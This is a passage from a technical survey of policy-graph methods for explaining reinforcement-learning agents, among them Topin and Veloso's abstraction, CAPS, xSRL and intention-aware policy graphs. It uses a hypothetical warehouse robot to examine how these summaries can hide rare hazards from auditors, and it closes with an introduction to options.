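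The hazard's importance in the formula depends on its share of its group, which can change as the splitting goes on. Suppose, as before, that all the people are in one zone that accounts for a tenth of the steps. If the algorithm splits by zone first, the hazard's share of the new group is one in 1,000, its importance rises to 1.6, and the next split exposes it. But the algorithm will split by zone only if the average values inside and outside the zone differ by more than about 3.3 units, and the hazard contributes just 0.05 units to that difference. Whether an auditor sees the hazard could therefore depend on something irrelevant, like how far the zone is from the loading dock.

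The share also depends on how someone collected the log. The warehouse robot has 80 million possible states, and a person is ahead in half of them. If an auditor has a simulator that can start the robot in any state, and samples states evenly instead of following the robot, "person ahead" has an importance of about 25 and is likely to be among the first splits. The edges of that graph would be wrong for everyday use because they would overstate how often a person is ahead, but the auditor could keep the groups and re-estimate the edges from an ordinary log. Sampling evenly relies on the value function being accurate in states that the robot has rarely or never visited.

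### Dangers that no threshold exposes

If the value function does not reflect the danger, q₀ and q₁ are equal and the importance is zero, however common the hazard is and however low the auditor sets ε. This happens if the reward leaves out collisions, and it can happen if the robot met so few people in training that its neural network gives the hazard state the same value as an open aisle. A network that has learned only a tenth of the true loss is nearly as bad, giving an importance of 0.05 for a hazard with a frequency of one in 10,000. Topin and Veloso note that other measures can replace the value function, so an auditor could use an estimate of the chance of a collision, with a threshold to match, but would have to know in advance to look for collisions.

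The features also limit the graph. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), whose alternative method *ASAP* groups states by which features the policy relies on, point out that Topin and Veloso's algorithm works only with yes/no features. If nobody has written a feature for "person ahead", or for something correlated with it, the graph can't separate states with a person ahead from states without one.

Testing features one at a time can also miss a danger that depends on two of them, although Topin and Veloso argue that at least one feature must have a high importance if a group mixes states the agent treats differently. Suppose the robot can carry a light or a heavy load, has a brake setting for each, and loses 50 units whenever the setting doesn't match the load. If all four combinations are equally common, the average value is the same for both loads and for both brake settings. Both importances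 are therefore zero, and the algorithm leaves the safe and dangerous states together even though the robot is in danger half the time.

### How a merged hazard looks to an auditor

At ε = 1, the graph for variant A can look almost the same as the graph for a safe robot. A safe robot brakes for people, so its "drives on" group contains no states with a person ahead. But the description of that group wouldn't mention people, because Topin and Veloso describe a group only by its action and the features the algorithm used to split it. If both robots also brake at stop lines, an auditor may see one node for driving on and one for braking in both graphs. The algorithm records which group each state belongs to, so an auditor who thinks to ask about people can look up a state with a person ahead and find it in variant A's "drives on" group.

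If a collision ends the run, the merged graph also contains a trace of the fault in the edge from "drives on" to the end node, which has a probability of about 0.00005. Someone simplifying the drawing could easily remove such an edge. Bekkemoen and Langseth, for example, left out every transition with a probability below 2% when they drew their graph of an agent playing Flappy Bird. *Behavior Graphs* (2026), a method for robots, also estimates its edges from counts, but every run ends in a node for success or one for failure. Failures therefore have their own node in the drawing, although the edge to it from a rare hazard has just as low a probability.

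### Variant B and the sort by action

Variant B accelerates only in the hazard state. The algorithm's first step puts "accelerates" in its own group before computing any importance. The hazard therefore gets a node regardless of its frequency, the loss, the value function or ε, provided that the sample includes at least one transition from the hazard state.

Suppose instead that variant B also accelerates on empty straights. A grouping by action alone would then miss the hazard, but the algorithm can still find it by value. If the robot accelerates on a tenth of all steps and the hazard again lowers the value by 50 units, the hazard makes up about one in 1,000 steps in the "accelerates" group. Its importance is 1.6, so the algorithm splits it off. If the robot accelerates on more than about a quarter of all steps, the importance falls below 1 and the algorithm leaves the hazard in the group,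 as it does for variant A.

### Tests in PrereqWorld

Topin and Veloso tested the algorithm in PrereqWorld, a simulated workshop they designed for the purpose. The agent has to make a particular item. Some items need others as ingredients, and making an item usually uses up its ingredients. A state lists whether the agent has each item. In one small example, the agent needs items 3 and 4 to make item 1, and needs item 4 to make item 3, so it makes 4, then 3, then 4 again, then 1. The agent loses 1 point for each step until it finishes. For each data point, Topin and Veloso generated 100 random workshops. For the two prediction tests, they ran 1,000 evaluations in each workshop.

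One test measured how well a graph built from some of the states could predict which features matter in a given state. The workshops had 15 items and 32,768 states. With transitions from 10% of the unfinished states, the graph correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time. With 80%, it was right 98.7% of the time. Topin and Veloso attribute the remaining errors to the order of the splits, since the algorithm always splits on the most important feature available and never revises a split. With 15 features to classify in each state, 93% accuracy means about one mistake per state, and 98.7% means one in every five states. They give no score for always guessing "unimportant", so it is hard to say how difficult the test was.

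They also used the graph to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead. This assumes that the next group depends only on the current one, although states within a group may lead to different groups. The predictions were consistently correct when the outcome of each action was certain. When ingredients sometimes survived being used, accuracy declined gradually as the predictions reached further ahead.

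The last test measured the size of the graph as the number of items rose from 5 to 30 and the number of states from 32 to 1,073,741,824. The number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items, and seemed to depend more on the number of actions the task required than on the number of states. These graphs were built from very large logs, which covered half of all unfinished states (about 268 million states for the largest workshops).

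PrereqWorld has no equivalent of the warehouse hazard. The only penalty is lost time, and the set-up makes no feature rare, since runs start from a random unfinished state in which each item except the final one is present half the time. The researchers calculated the policies and values exactly, so the tests don't show what happens when a neural network misjudges a state. Because the scores are averages, they don't show whether the 1.3% of wrong classifications were spread evenly or concentrated in a few unusual states. The tests also involved no human readers. In *CAPS*, McCalmone, Le and colleagues (2022) later showed one of these graphs to members of the public, and only 3% could identify both the agent's current node and its next action.

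Later work often evaluates these graphs by *fidelity*, the share of time steps on which the graph predicts the agent's real action. *ATA* (2025) describes a way to train agents so that their policies are easier to draw, which raised fidelity by up to 26.63% over the best earlier method. But a graph can have high fidelity and still fail to show the warehouse hazard. A graph that merges variant A's hazard with ordinary driving has a fidelity of 100%, because the robot drives on at the hazard too. A graph of variant B built from a log that missed the hazard has a fidelity of 99.99%.

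## CAPS: choosing the size of the graph for the reader

Topin and Veloso's threshold doesn't limit the number of nodes a reader has to take in. McCalmon and colleagues designed CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries) for people who know little or nothing about machine learning. It draws a policy graph, describes each node in plain English, and adds a penalty for every node. McCalmon and colleagues argue that the graph should be coarse because detail is useless if the reader can't follow it. An episode of 100 steps could produce a graph of 100 nodes, which would be accurate but almost unreadable.

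### From 500 steps to a graph

CAPS needs the agent's policy and value function, and a user who writes *predicates*, which are yes/no statements such as "the car is moving fast" or "there is a stop sign". The method has five steps:

1. Record fewer than 500 time steps, from one or more episodes. Each record contains the state, the action, the state's value, a measure of how strongly the policy preferred one action, and the next state.
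2. Sort the records into a tree of groups with CLTree, a clustering algorithm.
3. Cut the tree at some height. A cut near the root gives a few large groups, and a deeper cut gives many small ones.
4. Draw a node for each group, and edges that show which actions lead to which groups and how often.
5. Write a label for each node from the predicates, and outline the most critical nodes in red.

CLTree scatters artificial points evenly among the real records, then trains a decision tree to tell the two apart. The tree draws boundaries around the regions where real records are dense, and these regions become the groups. McCalmon and colleagues include the action and the value in the clustering because states that look alike don't always lead to the same behaviour.

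The user can choose the height of the cut. Otherwise, CAPS chooses the height that gives the lowest total of

value error + average action entropy + α × number of nodes.

The *action entropy* of a node is −Σ p(a) ln p(a), where p(a) is the share of the node's recorded steps on which the agent took action a. It is zero if the agent always took the same action and 0.69 if the agent split its steps evenly between two actions. The average gives every node equal weight, whether it contains two steps or 200.

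The value error compares two estimates of a node's value. One is the mean value of the states in the node. The other, computed from the graph, is the mean value of the nodes the agent moves to, weighted by the transition probabilities and multiplied by the discount γ. CAPS squares the difference and averages the result over the nodes.

Both errors fall as the graph grows, while the penalty rises. The chosen height is where more accuracy no longer justifies more nodes. This balance depends partly on the unit of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the value error by 100, which may change the size of the graph even though the behaviour is the same. The published formula also leaves out the reward for the step itself, which belongs in the second estimate. The omission hardly matters if every step has the same reward, but it matters a great deal if one state has a large negative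 reward.

A coarse node can also be ambiguous. In the graph for a blackjack agent, two nodes cover hands below 19 when the dealer has a strong card. The agent usually stops drawing cards there but sometimes takes another. The graph doesn't show whether the agent chooses at random or follows a rule that depends on the exact hand.

### What readers understood

McCalmon and colleagues tested the graphs on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. The car's engine is too weak to drive it straight up the hill on the right, so the car has to build momentum by rocking back and forth. Once the car is high on the left slope, the trained agent stops accelerating and lets it roll, which most people wouldn't expect.

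The researchers recruited 120 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each task showed one of three still frames (the car on the left slope, at the bottom or on the right slope), with or without a graph. Participants had to say which node matched the frame. The researchers then revealed the correct node and asked what the agent would do next. Besides CAPS, they tested Topin and Veloso's graph and a 2016 method by Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor, which illustrates each node with pictures.

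| Graph shown | Answers | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The abstract gives a more striking comparison, 80% against 10%, but those figures cover only the 20 answers in each group that took the longest. Across all answers it is 70% against 16%, still a very large difference. (The answers add up to 163. A later version of the paper gives 163 as the number of workers, so it is unclear whether some people answered more than once.)

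Accuracy without a graph was 3%, far below the third that people would get by guessing among three actions. People's intuition was therefore wrong on these frames, which makes any readable graph look especially useful. The comparison also confounds two differences between the graphs, because only CAPS had written labels. The study showed Topin and Veloso's graph without its feature-based descriptions, so people unsurprisingly couldn't match a picture of a car to an unlabelled circle.

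A comparison of CAPS graphs of different sizes gives better evidence on coarseness. The size that the objective selected gave the best combination of reader accuracy and low action entropy. Readers who found the right node got the action right about 90% of the time. With the selected graph, ten of the 46 answers had the wrong node, and only four had the right node but the wrong action. The main difficulty was finding the right node, and a smaller graph has fewer wrong nodes to choose from.

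The best summary also depends on what people need to know. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries of agents that work as a team. Its 20 participants answered questions about coordination better with a summary designed for that purpose than with separate policy graphs for each agent shown side by side.

Small graphs seemed to lose little fidelity. McCalmon and colleagues ran agents for about 2,000 steps in each of five environments and averaged the results over ten graphs per method. CAPS matched or beat the other two methods in four of the five environments. The exception was a simple grid task, where Topin and Veloso's method could practically memorise the action for each state. The CAPS graphs were about equally accurate for agents trained with an algorithm that produces deterministic policies and for agents trained with one that produces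 stochastic policies.

Neither test provides much evidence about rare behaviour. The three frames came from ordinary moments in one episode. In the fidelity test, a sample of 2,000 independently drawn steps would miss the warehouse hazard 82% of the time, and a single wrong prediction would lower the score by only 0.05 percentage points.

### The warehouse hazard in a CAPS graph

The first obstacle is that a small log will probably miss the hazard. As the earlier table shows, 500 independent steps miss it 95% of the time. If each encounter lasts ten steps, a continuous recording of 500 steps misses it about 99.5% of the time. The example on McCalmon and colleagues' code page uses just three episodes to explain the Mountain Car agent.

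Something similar happened in CAPS's own tests on Cartpole, where an agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart. The graph has no node for a fallen pole because, as CAPS explains, the agent did not fail during the recorded steps. A reader could easily conclude that the pole never falls. *StructRL* (2026), which uses graphs of recorded transitions to train agents, warns against this mistake with the phrase "unknown is not impossible".

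An auditor could record more steps, so suppose the log does contain the hazard. The rest of the method can still hide it.

**Clustering.** CLTree may well detect that having a person ahead is unusual. If half the artificial points have a person ahead and only one real record does, that feature marks a sharp boundary. But the region beyond that boundary contains one real record among hundreds of artificial points, so CLTree would treat it as nearly empty space. According to *FIND IT*, a paper on another clustering method, CLTree then prunes and merges regions to make clusters of a suitable size. A region with a single record is an obvious candidate for merging.

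**Choosing the height.** Suppose one of a graph's ten nodes contains 99 ordinary steps and one hazard step, and the agent always takes the same action within each of the other nodes. For variant B, which accelerates at the hazard and moves slowly elsewhere, the mixed node has an action entropy of 0.056, or 0.0056 when averaged over the ten nodes. Separating the hazard removes that error but adds α to the total, so the split is worthwhile only if α is below 0.0056. CAPS also cuts the whole tree at one height, so it may have to split several harmless groups to isolate the hazard.

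Variant A takes the same action at the hazard as elsewhere, so only the value error can distinguish the hazard. Suppose the expected loss of 50 units comes immediately and other rewards are negligible. If the hazard stays merged, it lowers the node's mean value by 0.5, which adds 0.5² / 10 = 0.025 to the total. If the hazard has its own node, the error there is 50 because the published formula omits the reward, and this adds 50² / 11, or about 227. The formula therefore strongly favours merging, which hides the hazard. Adding the reward would bring the error close to zero in both cases, but the penalty for an extra node would still favour merging.

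A node's label includes a predicate only if the predicate holds in more than a set share, β, of the node's recorded states. "Person ahead" holds in 1% of the mixed node's states, so with β at 50% the label would omit it and could include "the aisle is clear". Lowering β below 1% would add the hazard to the label, along with almost every other predicate that ever held there.

CAPS joins two predicates with "and" if they can both be true and are strongly correlated. Otherwise it uses "or", as with "moving fast" and "moving slowly", which can't both be true. It therefore also uses "or" for two unrelated predicates that are each true 90% of the time, although both are true 81% of the time.

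*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that describes a robot's policy and answers people's questions about it. McCalmon and colleagues adapted its labels for CAPS. They report that the original method includes a predicate only if it holds in every state in the group, so one unusual state can remove it. In Cartpole, this rule produced no description for one node and only "Cart is moving left" for another, where CAPS also described the pole and the cart's position. More data makes the problem worse, because a larger group is more likely to contain an exception.

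The empty labels are frustrating to read, but the strict rule has an advantage for an auditor. In the mixed node, a single hazard step removes "the aisle is clear". The auditor wouldn't learn that a person was ahead, but at least wouldn't read a statement that is false at the hazard. With CAPS, a label can be wrong for almost half the recorded states if β is 50%.

Writing a predicate for "person ahead" doesn't give the hazard its own node in CAPS either, because predicates affect only the labels. Saulières describes a later kind of policy graph in which predicates define the nodes. In such a graph, a single recorded hazard step would create a separate node.

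**Marking critical nodes.** CAPS treats a state as critical if the policy strongly prefers one action there. It averages the strength of this preference over the states in each node and marks the most critical 10% of nodes. For deterministic policies, it uses the gap between a state's highest and lowest Q-values instead.

Suppose variant A has a gap of 50 units at the hazard and 1 unit in ordinary states. If one step in 100 is at the hazard, the node's average gap is 1.49. A node where every state has a gap of 2 units would rank as more critical, even though none of its states is nearly as dangerous as the hazard. In larger nodes, the hazard affects the average even less. The rule also marks a fixed share of the nodes, so a red outline can appear in a graph where no decision matters much.

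CAPS lets an auditor who suspects a problem move further down the tree to a finer graph, which is useful if the log contains the relevant steps.

### Adding the chance of failure

In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) added two numbers to each node: the expected number of steps until the agent finishes and the chance that it fails. To estimate the chance of failure, they trained a neural network on about 100,000 recorded states. For the warehouse robot, that many states would include about ten hazard steps, so the network might learn something about the danger. But the graph still comes from fewer than 500 steps. If one of those is a hazard step with a 50% chance of failure, and it shares a node with 99 safe steps, the node shows only a 0.5% chance.

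The revised tool also lets people ask what would happen if the agent took a different action in a critical node. About 50 students tried it. For a simple grid task, their confidence in their understanding rose in 29% of cases and fell in 20%. For Mountain Car, it rose in 48% and fell in 18%. The abstract reports that 68.2% became more confident, which corresponds to 30 of the 44 Mountain Car participants, but the paper's table records an increase for only 21. More confidence isn't necessarily good for an auditor, who could become very confident about a graph that leaves out the hazard.

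Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) extended CAPS for safety in *xSRL*. They train one function to predict the agent's future reward and another to predict its future safety violations, then print both estimates in each node. Some of their agents have a separate safety policy that can take over from the normal one. For these agents, the graph also labels each node as serving the task or safety, depending on which policy made most of the decisions there. Both additions hide exceptions in the same way as CAPS, because the risk estimate is an average over the node and a single safety intervention among 100 decisions doesn't change the label.

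*xSRL* also searches for dangerous states separately from the graph. It defines a state as safety-critical if the predicted risk of the agent's action there exceeds a threshold, regardless of how often the agent visits the state or which node contains it. If a collision counts as one violation, variant A's hazard has a risk of at least 0.5, so it would qualify under any threshold below 0.5. The search covers 500 episodes instead of 500 steps. With 100 steps per episode, it would include five hazard steps on average, although it could still miss all of them if they come in runs.

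The researchers then force the agent to take harmful actions in critical states and draw a second graph of the result. A developer can compare the two graphs to see where mistakes are most dangerous, then add a safety policy that takes over when the predicted risk is high. In a navigation task, attacks at a 50% rate reduced the agent's safety by about 72%. However, Shefin and colleagues chose states to attack only from nodes with a high average risk. They would have missed a rare hazard inside a node with a low average risk, even though their definition of a critical state would have included it.

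The graphs were also much less accurate than an auditor would want. They correctly predicted 63.4% of the normal agent's actions, 42.8% of actions under attack, and only 32% to 34% of actions by the three agents trained or patched for safety. Normalised errors in predicted risk ranged from 33% to 63%.

Shefin and colleagues recruited 270 people to compare *xSRL*, plain CAPS graphs, and risk and reward estimates for single states. The researchers asked them what an agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would succeed. For unsafe agents, people got 60.37% of the answers right with both *xSRL* and CAPS, so *xSRL*'s added estimates gave no measurable help with the agents that an auditor most needs to understand. For safe agents, they got 77.4% right with *xSRL* and 73.7% with CAPS, a difference of ten answers out of 270. (CAPS averaged 64.5% in the separate results for the three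 safe agents, so *xSRL*'s advantage there may be larger.)

Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents, one with a safety patch and one without. With CAPS, 76 of 90 chose correctly, compared with 73 of 90 with *xSRL* and 63 of 90 with the estimates for single states. They had already watched videos in which the unpatched agent failed under attack and a patched one succeeded, so some may not have needed a graph.

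## Four descriptions of the same Overcooked agents

CAPS uses predicates only to label the nodes of a policy graph. If predicates define the nodes instead, two states share a node only if every predicate has the same value in both, so whoever writes the predicates decides what the graph can distinguish. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) builds four such graphs for each of several agents that play the cooking game Overcooked. Only the predicates differ between an agent's four graphs, so comparing them gives some idea of how useful a particular distinction is.

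### Why detail needs data

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues judge a graph by its *interpretability*, meaning that the reader can understand and use an explanation, and its *reliability*, meaning that the explanation is true of the agent. Extra predicates can make a graph more interpretable by giving the reader more of the terms needed to make sense of a decision, but they can also produce too many nodes to read. Reliability can improve because the extra predicates separate states in which the agent acts differently, or suffer because each node has fewer observations.

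The second problem is that a finer description leaves fewer observations per node, and the method relies on counts of observed behavior because it has no access to the agent's policy or reward. Suppose a log of the warehouse robot contains 40 steps with a person ahead, and the robot brakes on 20 of them. The estimate of 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If a new predicate divides those steps evenly among eight walking directions for the person, each node has five steps and the standard error rises to 22 points. For an ordinary state with 40,000 steps, the same division raises the standard error only from 0.25 points to 0.7. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that the critical states, which most need explaining, are often infrequent. *StructRL* describes the same trade-off for its training graphs, where a coarse description merges states that need different decisions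 and a fine one spreads the data across too many states.

### The traffic light

One way to compare descriptions is by action entropy, which measures uncertainty about the agent's next action. CAPS also uses this measure. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues weight each node by its visit frequency, and they use a hypothetical traffic light to show how this can go wrong.

The light is yellow on 50% of steps, red on 45% and green on 5%. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Moving up earns a reward at green and a penalty at red, and nothing else matters. The agent always moves up at green and left at yellow. At red it picks left, down or right at random, so it never incurs the penalty. One description keeps green separate and merges the other two colours, while the other keeps red separate:

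| | Green kept separate | Red kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for the merged colours | left 68%, down 16%, right 16% | left 91%, up 9% |
| Average action entropy, recomputed | 1.15 bits | 0.95 bits |
| Average action entropy, as printed | 0.89 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Reward of a copy that follows the graph | same as the agent's | 9% of the agent's |

Lower entropy is supposed to be better, so the measure prefers the description that hides what the agent does at green. Green is so rare that merging it with yellow adds little uncertainty on average, even though the whole reward depends on it. (Abel's average mismatch has the same preference, with 0.44 bits against 0.24.)

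The printed entropies don't follow from the stated probabilities. When red is separate, it contributes 0.45 × log₂ 3 = 0.71 bits, and the merged yellow and green contribute another 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24. The paper's 0.71 therefore seems to leave out the merged group. The corrected entropies are in the same order as the printed ones, so the paper's argument still holds.

Weighting nodes equally, as CAPS does, would reverse the ranking here, with 0.61 bits when green is separate and 1.01 when red is. But a rare node would then count as much as a common one, even if it were harmless. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn against another shortcut, looking for critical states where the agent's action is nearly certain. The agent's action at red is at least as uncertain as anywhere else in this example, yet moving up there is the one mistake that incurs a penalty.

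Even the better description can hide a fault from an auditor. If a faulty agent occasionally moved up at red, the merged entry would show a small percentage for "up", and the auditor couldn't tell whether those moves happened at red or at yellow, where they are harmless.

### Four graphs, tested by copying the agent

The experiment used Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents make onion soup. The agents have to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it with a dish and deliver it. In a layout called Random 0, a counter divides the kitchen. The agent on the left has to pass onions and dishes across the counter, because only the agent on the right can reach the pots and the delivery point.

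The coarsest description, D1, records what the agent is holding, the state of each pot, and the next move towards each kind of object. To D1, D2 adds what the partner is holding, D3 adds the partner's direction (north, north-east and so on), and D4 adds both. For each graph, the researchers recorded 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. They built a copy of the agent that looks up its current node and draws an action from the probabilities listed there, and compared the copy's reward with the original's.

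The table covers an agent trained to work with a partner that imitates human players. The original agent earned 108 points per episode in Random 0 and 251 in Simple, a cramped kitchen with one pot.

| Description | Action entropy in Random 0 | Copy's reward in Random 0 | Copy's reward in Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1.70 bits | 0 | 190 |
| D2 (adds what the partner holds) | 1.57 bits | 0 | 217 |
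| D3 (adds where the partner is) | 1.65 bits | 109 | 226 |
| D4 (adds both) | 1.49 bits | 117 | 244 |

These rewards assume that the paper's table lists the copy's reward minus the original's, although the paper defines the difference the other way round. The table gives −107.99 for D1 and D2 in Random 0, and the agent's average reward there is exactly 107.99, so these copies must have earned nothing. Under the paper's definition, they would have earned twice as much as the agent.

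In Random 0, then, knowing what the partner held didn't help the copy, while knowing where the partner stood was enough for it to match the agent. Someone who chose between D2 and D3 by action entropy would pick D2, and the number of nodes would be no better a guide. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024) applied the same four descriptions to another agent in this layout, and D2 gave 3,089 nodes while D3 gave 2,696. The choice of distinctions in a description can therefore matter more than the number of them.

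Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues had already reported in *Explainable agents adapt to Human behaviour* that a graph could replace an agent trained with a human-like partner only if the predicates covered collaboration. The Random 0 result is narrower, because D2 fails there even though it has a predicate about the partner.

Nobody has explained why the copy scores exactly zero. An agent that moved at random in the same layout, with a different partner, averaged 7.6 points, so the copy is probably stuck. Domènech i Vila and colleagues saw something similar in copies that always take the most common action. Their D2 copy in Random 0 spent 31% of its steps in states that its graph did not contain, compared with 0.3% or less for the other three.

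### Where the pattern breaks down

In the Simple layout, every description produced a working copy of the agent, and more detail brought the copy steadily closer to the original. In the Unident_s layout, extra detail made no useful difference. Copies of the human-trained agent scored 11 to 14 points below its 102, and the copy made from the most detailed description scored lowest. The partner was doing all the work in that layout, and the agent had learned almost nothing that a predicate could capture.

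The results for an agent trained from scratch with an equally new partner are harder to interpret. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report that its copies in Random 0 came within 3% to 5% of its reward under all four descriptions, which would make the partner's position unimportant. Yet Domènech i Vila and colleagues, who tested the same agent, report that copies needed the predicate for the partner's position to get good results. The figures from Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues are also suspiciously neat, because each difference is a whole percentage of the agent's reward, to the second decimal place. They look like estimates entered by hand, so they are weak evidence of an exception. The main result comes from only one trained agent in one layout.

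More detailed descriptions also left more situations without an entry in the graph. The full set of predicates allows 37,324,800 combinations, but the largest graph Domènech i Vila and colleagues built had 8,566 nodes. In a layout with narrow corridors, their copies met 197 unfamiliar states under D1 and 1,260 under D4, and the share of steps spent in them doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%. In an unfamiliar state, a copy uses the probabilities of a node that differs in one predicate, or acts at random if there is no such node.

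A simplified graph can describe an agent that behaves differently from the original. Copies that always took the most common action beat the originals in two layouts but failed in the one with narrow corridors. In that layout, copies that used the full probabilities scored almost as well as the originals. In the traffic light example, a copy that always took the most common action would never move up at green if the graph merged green with yellow.

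### What a matching reward can miss

Reward is a better test than entropy because it gives more weight to decisions with large consequences. But two agents can earn the same reward in different ways. Domènech i Vila and colleagues describe an earlier test on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, in which an agent succeeded in 78.7% of runs and its copy in 78.2%, but the correlation between their cart movements was only 0.26.

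Rare hazards are even harder to detect. Suppose a graph of variant B, the warehouse robot that accelerates towards people, merges the hazard with ordinary steps. The copy will almost never accelerate at the hazard, so it is safer than the real robot. If the real robot loses 50 units on one step in 10,000, their rewards differ by about 2 units on average in a 400-step episode. If rewards vary as much as they did for the human-trained agent in Random 0, 500 episodes leave an uncertainty of about 2 units in each robot's average, so the test could easily miss the difference. For variant A, a matching reward is no more informative than perfect fidelity was.

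### Asking what the agent is likely to bring about

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues propose a further test that depends on the reader's own guesses about the agent. The reader defines a *desire*, which consists of a set of target states and an action that would fulfil the desire there. For serving soup, the target states are those in which the agent holds soup and faces the delivery point, and the action is "interact". The *intention* in a state s, written I(s), is the probability that the agent will eventually fulfil the desire from there. Despite the psychological names, it is a calculation on the graph. Outside the target states,

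I(s) = Σ P(a, s′ | s) I(s′),

summed over every action a and next state s′. In a target state, I(s) is the probability of the fulfilling action plus the same sum over the other actions. The algorithm starts from the target states and works backwards.

A *commitment threshold*, C, sets how high the intention must be before the graph can offer it as an explanation. Two measures follow:

- The *attributed intention probability* is the share of time the agent spends in states where the intention is at least C. It estimates interpretability.
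- The *expected intention probability* is the average intention in those states, weighted by visits. It estimates reliability.

Raising C leaves more behaviour unexplained but makes the remaining explanations more reliable. With C at 0.5, the agent trained from scratch in Random 0 had an attributed intention 77% of the time, with a 91% chance of fulfilling it according to the graph. In Simple, the agents that specialised in serving had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time. A randomly acting agent also got a high reliability score, but only in states where it spent less than 0.1% of its time, so an auditor needs to know both how often the agent has an attributed intention and how likely it is to fulfil it.

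Both measures use the graph's probabilities, so a high score doesn't prove that the graph is right. In Random 0, the measures hardly differed between the four descriptions of the human-trained agent, although two of the copies earned nothing.

An auditor can also define an unsafe desire, such as driving on with a person ahead. If the predicates include "person ahead" and the log contains the hazard, variant A has an intention of 1 in that state. The measures would then show that the agent has an unsafe intention 0.01% of the time and is certain to fulfil it, and averaging would not hide this. However, a state that leads to the hazard once in 10,000 steps can show no danger, because the algorithm usually ignores contributions of 0.0001 or less to save time.

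### Finding the stretches that the graph can't explain

The same calculation can help a reader revise a graph. The researchers run the agent again, plot its intentions step by step, and look for two problems. In an *unintentional region*, no intention reaches the threshold, perhaps because nobody has defined the relevant desire. In an *unfulfilled region*, a high intention fades or goes unfulfilled for a long time. This can happen because desires conflict, the agent is poorly trained, or the description merges states in which the agent behaves differently.

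One run of the human-trained agent in Random 0 contained both. From about step 200 to step 280, the agent had no attributed intention. Both pots held soup and the agent needed a dish, but its partner kept passing onions. After step 300, it stood beside the delivery point with soup in hand and an onion on the counter in front of it. It alternated between trying to interact with the onion's tile and turning away, and did not deliver the soup. The graph, built from 1,500 episodes, had no node for this state. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear of onions and had never encountered one there while carrying soup.

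The plot marks states that are missing from the graph, which is valuable to an auditor. CAPS's Cartpole graph, by contrast, had no node for a fallen pole and no indication that it was missing. The discovery also took less luck than it might seem, because although any particular missing state is rare, there are millions of possible combinations, and an agent can easily run into one that the graph lacks.

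### Follow-up work on real driving

In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 830 recorded driving scenes of about 20 seconds each. The paper refers to an autonomous vehicle, but according to HPAI-BSC, the research group behind the method, people were driving. Eleven predicates describe the car and its surroundings, which allows 122,880 combinations, but the scenes contain only about 33,000 frames.

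The traffic-light problem arose by accident in the data. The map shows where the lights are but not their colour, so scenes with red and green lights fall into the same group. The researchers assumed that every light was red and defined the desire as braking or stopping. Once the desire was attributed, the car fulfilled it 83.6% of the time. In the other 16.4%, the car neither slowed nor stopped, and the graph can't distinguish drivers who passed a green light from drivers who ran a red one. Montese and colleagues think green lights are the more likely explanation. More scenes wouldn't settle the question unless they recorded the colour of the lights.

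They also defined unsafe desires, and could attribute at least one of them 6.2% of the time. The most common was ignoring a stop sign, at 3.2%. The definition covers any moment when the car moves near a stop sign without braking, even if the driver brakes a second later, so this figure is not a rate of traffic violations. They found no stop-sign desires in the graph for night driving, possibly because the night scenes came from areas without stop signs. An auditor who saw only the zero could mistake it for evidence of good behaviour.

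In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) returned to Overcooked using only the most detailed description, without entropy or the traffic light. They found that the human-trained agent in Random 0 spent 80% of its time waiting for onions. Its measured intentions were low because its partner gave it nothing to cook with, a cause that could not be identified from the measure alone. They acknowledge that the method can't be used to reason about transitions missing from the log, and they have not tested it with human readers.

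Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, proposes a way to separate an agent's choices from its opportunities. The *potential intention* is the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. When a person is ahead, any warehouse robot has a high potential intention to drive on, because any of them could do it. A safe robot's actual intention is near zero, while variant A's equals its potential intention. On ordinary steps the two robots may look alike, since neither is likely to meet anyone soon. The proposal is work in progress and has no published results yet.

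## Options and landmarks: summarizing behaviour over stretches of time

Policy graphs usually describe an agent one time step at a time. A warehouse manager would be more likely to say that the robot fetches a load, carries it to the dock and recharges. That description is coarser in time, because each activity covers hundreds of steps. It may hide a rare hazard, depending on which details of each activity it includes.

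### What an option is

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave such stretches a formal definition that researchers still use. An *option* has three parts:

- an *initiation set* I, which contains the states where the option can start
- a policy π, which chooses the actions while the option runs
- a *termination condition* β(s), which is the probability that the option stops when it reaches state s.

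For the option "carry the load to the dock", I contains the states in which the robot is loaded, π is its driving policy, and β is 1 at the dock and 0 elsewhere.

To plan with options, an agent needs a model of what each one leads to. If option o starts in state s and runs for k steps, the model consists of

r(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k]

p(s′ | s, o) = Σ γ^k P(o ends in s′ after k steps), summed over k.

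The first part is the expected discounted reward while the option runs. The second part combines where the option ends and how long it takes. With a discount γ of 0.99, the entry for the dock is 0.134 if the option is certain to arrive there after 200 steps, and 0.018 if it is certain to arrive after 400.

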